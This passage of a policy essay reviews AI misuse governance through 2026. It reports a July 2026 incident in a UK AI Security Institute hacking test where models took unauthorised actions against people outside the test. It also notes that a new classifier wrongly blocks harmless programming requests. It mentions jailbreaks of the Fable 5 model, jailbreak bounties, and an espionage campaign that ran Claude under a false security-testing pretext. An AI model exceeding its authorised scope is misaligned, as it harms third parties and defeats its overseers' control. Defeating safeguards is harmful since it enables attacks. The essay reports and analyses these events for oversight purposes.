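Even if the right people have access, their advantage won't last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI also expected capable open-weight models. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much software people fix before such models are available.

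### Are the flaws getting fixed?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked Glasswing's findings since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives his count from Anthropic's data of 2 November. Anthropic reported 37,966 findings in open-source software. Its ledger listed 7,349 of them individually and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

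The count of 217 probably makes Glasswing look worse than it is. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 629 findings with a published fix, whether or not the maintainer had answered Anthropic's report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Most of the 37,966 were candidates that Anthropic had not yet reported to maintainers. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic said in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, had contained over five times as many patches as usual. Cornelißen added that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

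But 12% is still low, and some of the reports were poor. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were awaiting a verdict. Claude also tends to rate findings as more severe than maintainers do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

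Garrity also found only two cases of attackers exploiting any of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated. This is weak evidence, because attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws first.

Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by October staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The new service scans projects for free if their maintainers ask, and nearly 5,000 unchecked reports had already gone to maintainers who wanted every finding. Sending reports unchecked is faster but leaves the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In August Anthropic had announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which should help more directly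 if it pays people to check and repair code.

The flood of reports is also changing how maintainers handle disclosure. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so for these flaws it has given up the private warning that responsible disclosure depends on.

### Red teaming before release

By 2025 the leading companies routinely red-teamed their models before major releases, as participants in the 2017 workshop had hoped. OpenAI had hired more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its 2023 launch. Companies now automate part of the work. SC Media reported that Anthropic trained Fable 5's safeguards partly on attacks generated by its automated red-teaming systems.

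Outsiders still find security flaws that companies miss. Anthropic let US and UK government testers attack several versions of the filters on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and the testers found weaknesses before and after release.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models in this way, but companies can still largely choose which outsiders take part. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of a model, Mythos 5.1, for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

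### Bounties and disclosure of AI flaws

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 follow-up by Brundage, Avin and a larger group of co-authors, proposed that bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, also cover the safety of AI systems. Companies were slow to adopt this. OpenAI's first bounty programme, in 2023, paid for ordinary security bugs but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

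By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of dangerous biology questions. These programmes were narrow, and researchers had to apply or wait for an invitation. Google's AI bounty, announced in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks, which Google asked users to report through the product instead.

AI researchers have also begun to use responsible disclosure. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later, as they might have for a browser flaw. This is progress since 2018, when Brundage complained about the lack of discussion of such disclosure.

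The reporting of AI flaws by outside researchers still depends heavily on goodwill. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argued that it was far less developed than the reporting of software flaws. The paper called for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a way to alert several companies at once, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Without legal protection, a researcher who tests a model's safeguards may be breaking the company's terms of use and can lose their account.

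### Reports on misuse

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports on people who misuse their models. OpenAI began in 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Google and Anthropic were publishing such reports regularly by 2025.

Anthropic described the best-known case in November 2025. A group it believed was Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. The identity checks that both companies introduced in 2026 make such a claim harder to fake.

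Several security researchers complained that Anthropic's report lacked the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations need to find out whether the same group has attacked them. Company reports like this one can't show whether misuse is rising overall, because each company sees only its own service, chooses which cases to publish, and counts them in its own way. They also miss most of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. A shared body like the ISAC in the 2018 report could collect technical traces and pass them to defenders, but in 2026 an ISAC for AI was still only planned.

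## Did governments work with technical researchers?

The British parliament was already studying AI when the 2018 report appeared. Imperial College London's *What does artificial intelligence mean for cyber security* (2018) reports that a House of Lords committee had questioned Chris Hankin, a professor who co-directed a security research institute, about AI and cyberattacks. The committee published its findings on 16 April 2018, two months after the "Malicious Use" report came out.

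Three of the House of Lords AI committee's 74 recommendations concerned criminal misuse. Like Brundage and colleagues, the committee wanted researchers to think about how others might use their work to cause harm. It went further than their advice to take dual use seriously, because it also wanted public funders to refuse grants unless applicants explained how their research might be misused and what they would do about it. The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) quotes and answers all three. Neither these recommendations nor the answers mention the *Malicious Use* report, so the similarity doesn't show that it influenced the committee or the government.

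The government's reply changed little. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, agreed with the proposal on grants but said it would rely on its existing ethics reviews. Ministers left the question of who should advise researchers on misuse to a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which they were still setting up. They also agreed with the committee that general AI regulation would be premature, in keeping with the 2018 report's proviso against impeding research. When the Lords checked on progress in December 2020, they concluded that the government still needed to coordinate its AI policy better and start putting ethical principles into practice (UK Parliament, *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report*, 2020).

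In the United States, Congress mostly asked for advice. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The commission reported in 2021. Jack Clark, a co-author of the "Malicious Use" report, testified about deepfakes to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019. Congress also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. These efforts brought technical people and officials together, but none of them let officials examine a company's model before release.

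### Government testers

In November 2023, the UK founded the AI Safety Institute and hired researchers who could test models themselves, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute is part of the UK's science and technology department, and Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It is the closest match to the 2018 report's first recommendation, though the report did not propose a testing body.

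In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fraud, and would not work on bias. Brundage and colleagues had made almost the same distinction in 2018 by leaving biased algorithms out of their definition of malicious use.

Much of the institute's published work is about hacking. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can break into them. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the institute had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Once models can complete a test, it no longer shows which of them is more dangerous, so the institute has to keep building harder ones.

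The AI Security Institute has also measured how long defenders have before a dangerous capability becomes freely available. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This finding helps anyone deciding how long to restrict a model like Mythos, and a company has less reason than a government to publish it.

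Testing dangerous models is itself risky. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's hacking tests in July 2026, models took unauthorised actions against people outside the test, though these actions caused no real-world harm.

The US announced an AI Safety Institute, within NIST, in the same month as the UK. A year later the American institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its founding members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They test models for dangers in nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. A single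 agency could hardly do this alone, because the experts who can judge the accuracy of a model's advice on nuclear material work in the national laboratories, and much of what they know is secret. NIST attributes the approach to a presidential memorandum on national security.

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). TRAINS kept growing and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. But by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). CAISI's staff now work closely with policymakers, but outside researchers cannot check their unpublished findings or tell whether politics has affected them.

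### Who may test Mythos?

The UK institute tests models before release only with companies' permission. In September 2026, Anthropic decided to leave it out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, which showed how easily the institute can lose that access.

Anthropic did not directly explain in public why it had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. It announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR, an outside non-profit research group, examined the model's ability to speed up AI research. The UK's Cabinet Office replied only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

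Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The request probably explains the decision about Mythos 5.1. But the UK institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, so either the US had already finished reviewing Astra or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

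According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, which the companies released on 22 September. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, and The Straits Times also covered the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Voluntary access therefore depends on the company's home government as well as on the company. A British law requiring testing before a company sells a model in the UK would only partly solve this, because it would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. Britain still had an interest in testing it, because an attacker can use an American model against a British hospital.

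### Sharing information about threats

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

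Unlike the group that the 2018 report modelled on an ISAC, the AI-ISAC would share only information, such as warnings about new phishing methods or flaws in AI models, and not hazardous tools. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could not give a launch date and called the plan a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. By December the AI-ISAC had apparently still not opened.

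The US government first launched a different body, called Gold Eagle. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office to bring AI developers together with providers of essential services, so they could share the software flaws that AI finds and avoid duplicating work. The programme started in July and includes developers of open-weight models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It can help set priorities for repairs but cannot order a company to fix anything, and at its launch officials had not decided which agency would run it day to day or how to protect the sensitive data it would hold, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

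Gold Eagle addresses the problem Glasswing ran into, that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to repair first. That would be useful, but people would still have to write and install the patches.

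CISA's role has become uncertain. The agency was due to help set up the AI-ISAC and takes part in Gold Eagle, but in the autumn the White House left it out of public discussions about a new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the task force might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. In August, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, said in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) that any attempt to name a lead agency would start a turf war.

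### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls on both. This was the clearest test of the 2018 report's condition that limits on research should bring proportionate benefits.

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write an exploit. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Its directive barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone, probably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Within days, cybersecurity experts urged the government to lift the ban. Anthropic later said the jailbreak had not exposed any hacking ability unique to its Mythos-class models.

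*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes how access returned in steps. The government first let some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 19 days, and Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos.

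Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier, a small AI system that watches conversations and blocks harmful requests. The company said the classifier stopped the Amazon jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic started drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened a programme for outside researchers to report other jailbreaks.

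On the public evidence, the directive did not meet the proviso. It produced a better safeguard and perhaps a common way to judge the next jailbreak. But Anthropic could have fixed one jailbreak in Fable 5 while the public kept using the model. There was even less reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted defenders, who already had permission to do most of what the jailbreak allowed. The government may have known of a danger that it did not disclose, but if so, outsiders had no way to weigh the benefit against 19 days of lost work.

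The 2018 report warned against repeating the export controls on cryptography, which struggled because anyone with a copy of the code could pass it on. The directive's controls on Fable and Mythos cut off users abroad at once because the weights were on servers to which Anthropic controlled access. They would have done nothing about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### What is law and what is voluntary

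For several years, AI developers' most detailed commitments were voluntary. In July 2023, leading companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. An executive order that October required developers of the largest models to give the government their red-teaming results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The list below gives the main measures that applied to the leading developers at the end of 2026.

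| Measure | Status | Main duties relevant to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, fines for breaking them in August 2026 | For the most capable models: test them, including by red teaming; reduce serious risks; protect the model from theft; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers |
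| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| UK pre-release testing | Voluntary | Let the AI Security Institute test new models |

The European law is the strongest of these because it requires testing and its exemptions for open-source models exclude the most capable ones. California mainly requires companies to say what they will do and then do it. SB 53's whistleblower protections match an idea that Brundage and colleagues listed for further research. A California law signed in September 2018 matches another of those ideas by banning people from using an undisclosed bot to sell something or influence a vote. The EFF opposed early versions of that law because it feared they would restrict anonymous speech.

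Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are set. The accord gives no one the legal power to stop a release, even if an auditor finds a serious problem.

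But "voluntary" only loosely describes relations between the White House and AI companies in 2026. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. In October, the new task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. In November, it was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

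Informal requests let a government act quickly on technical advice, which is useful when models improve every few months. But they are hard for outsiders to examine or appeal. By 2026 the US government had far more technical expertise than in 2018, but it used much of its influence without written rules.

### Who else joined the discussion?

The report's fourth recommendation was to involve more kinds of people. Nearly all of its 26 authors worked at British or American institutions. Thirty countries commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. The first edition, published in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors. Malicious use is one of the report's three main categories of risk. A second edition followed in February 2026, without US support.

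That project came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, near London, in November 2023. The Lords committee had asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019, focused more on ethics than security. At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that named intentional misuse as a source of serious risk. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi included more countries and covered more subjects, which gave more people a say but left less time to discuss misuse.

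Campaign groups now draft AI bills as well as commenting on other people's proposals. ControlAI, for example, drafted a British bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel took up the bill in September 2026. No comparable group was drafting AI bills for MPs in 2018. The bill is unlikely to become law without government support.

Many people still say they are left out. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, signed an open letter calling it a closed event dominated by big technology companies. They argued that the workers and communities most affected by AI had been marginalised. A private meeting may suit a discussion of how to stop people making weapons, but it is less suitable for discussing fraud and surveillance, because victims know things about those harms that people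 in laboratories do not.

Poorer countries also complain of being left out of AI governance. A United Nations advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting open to every member state, but neither can require an AI company to let anyone test its models.
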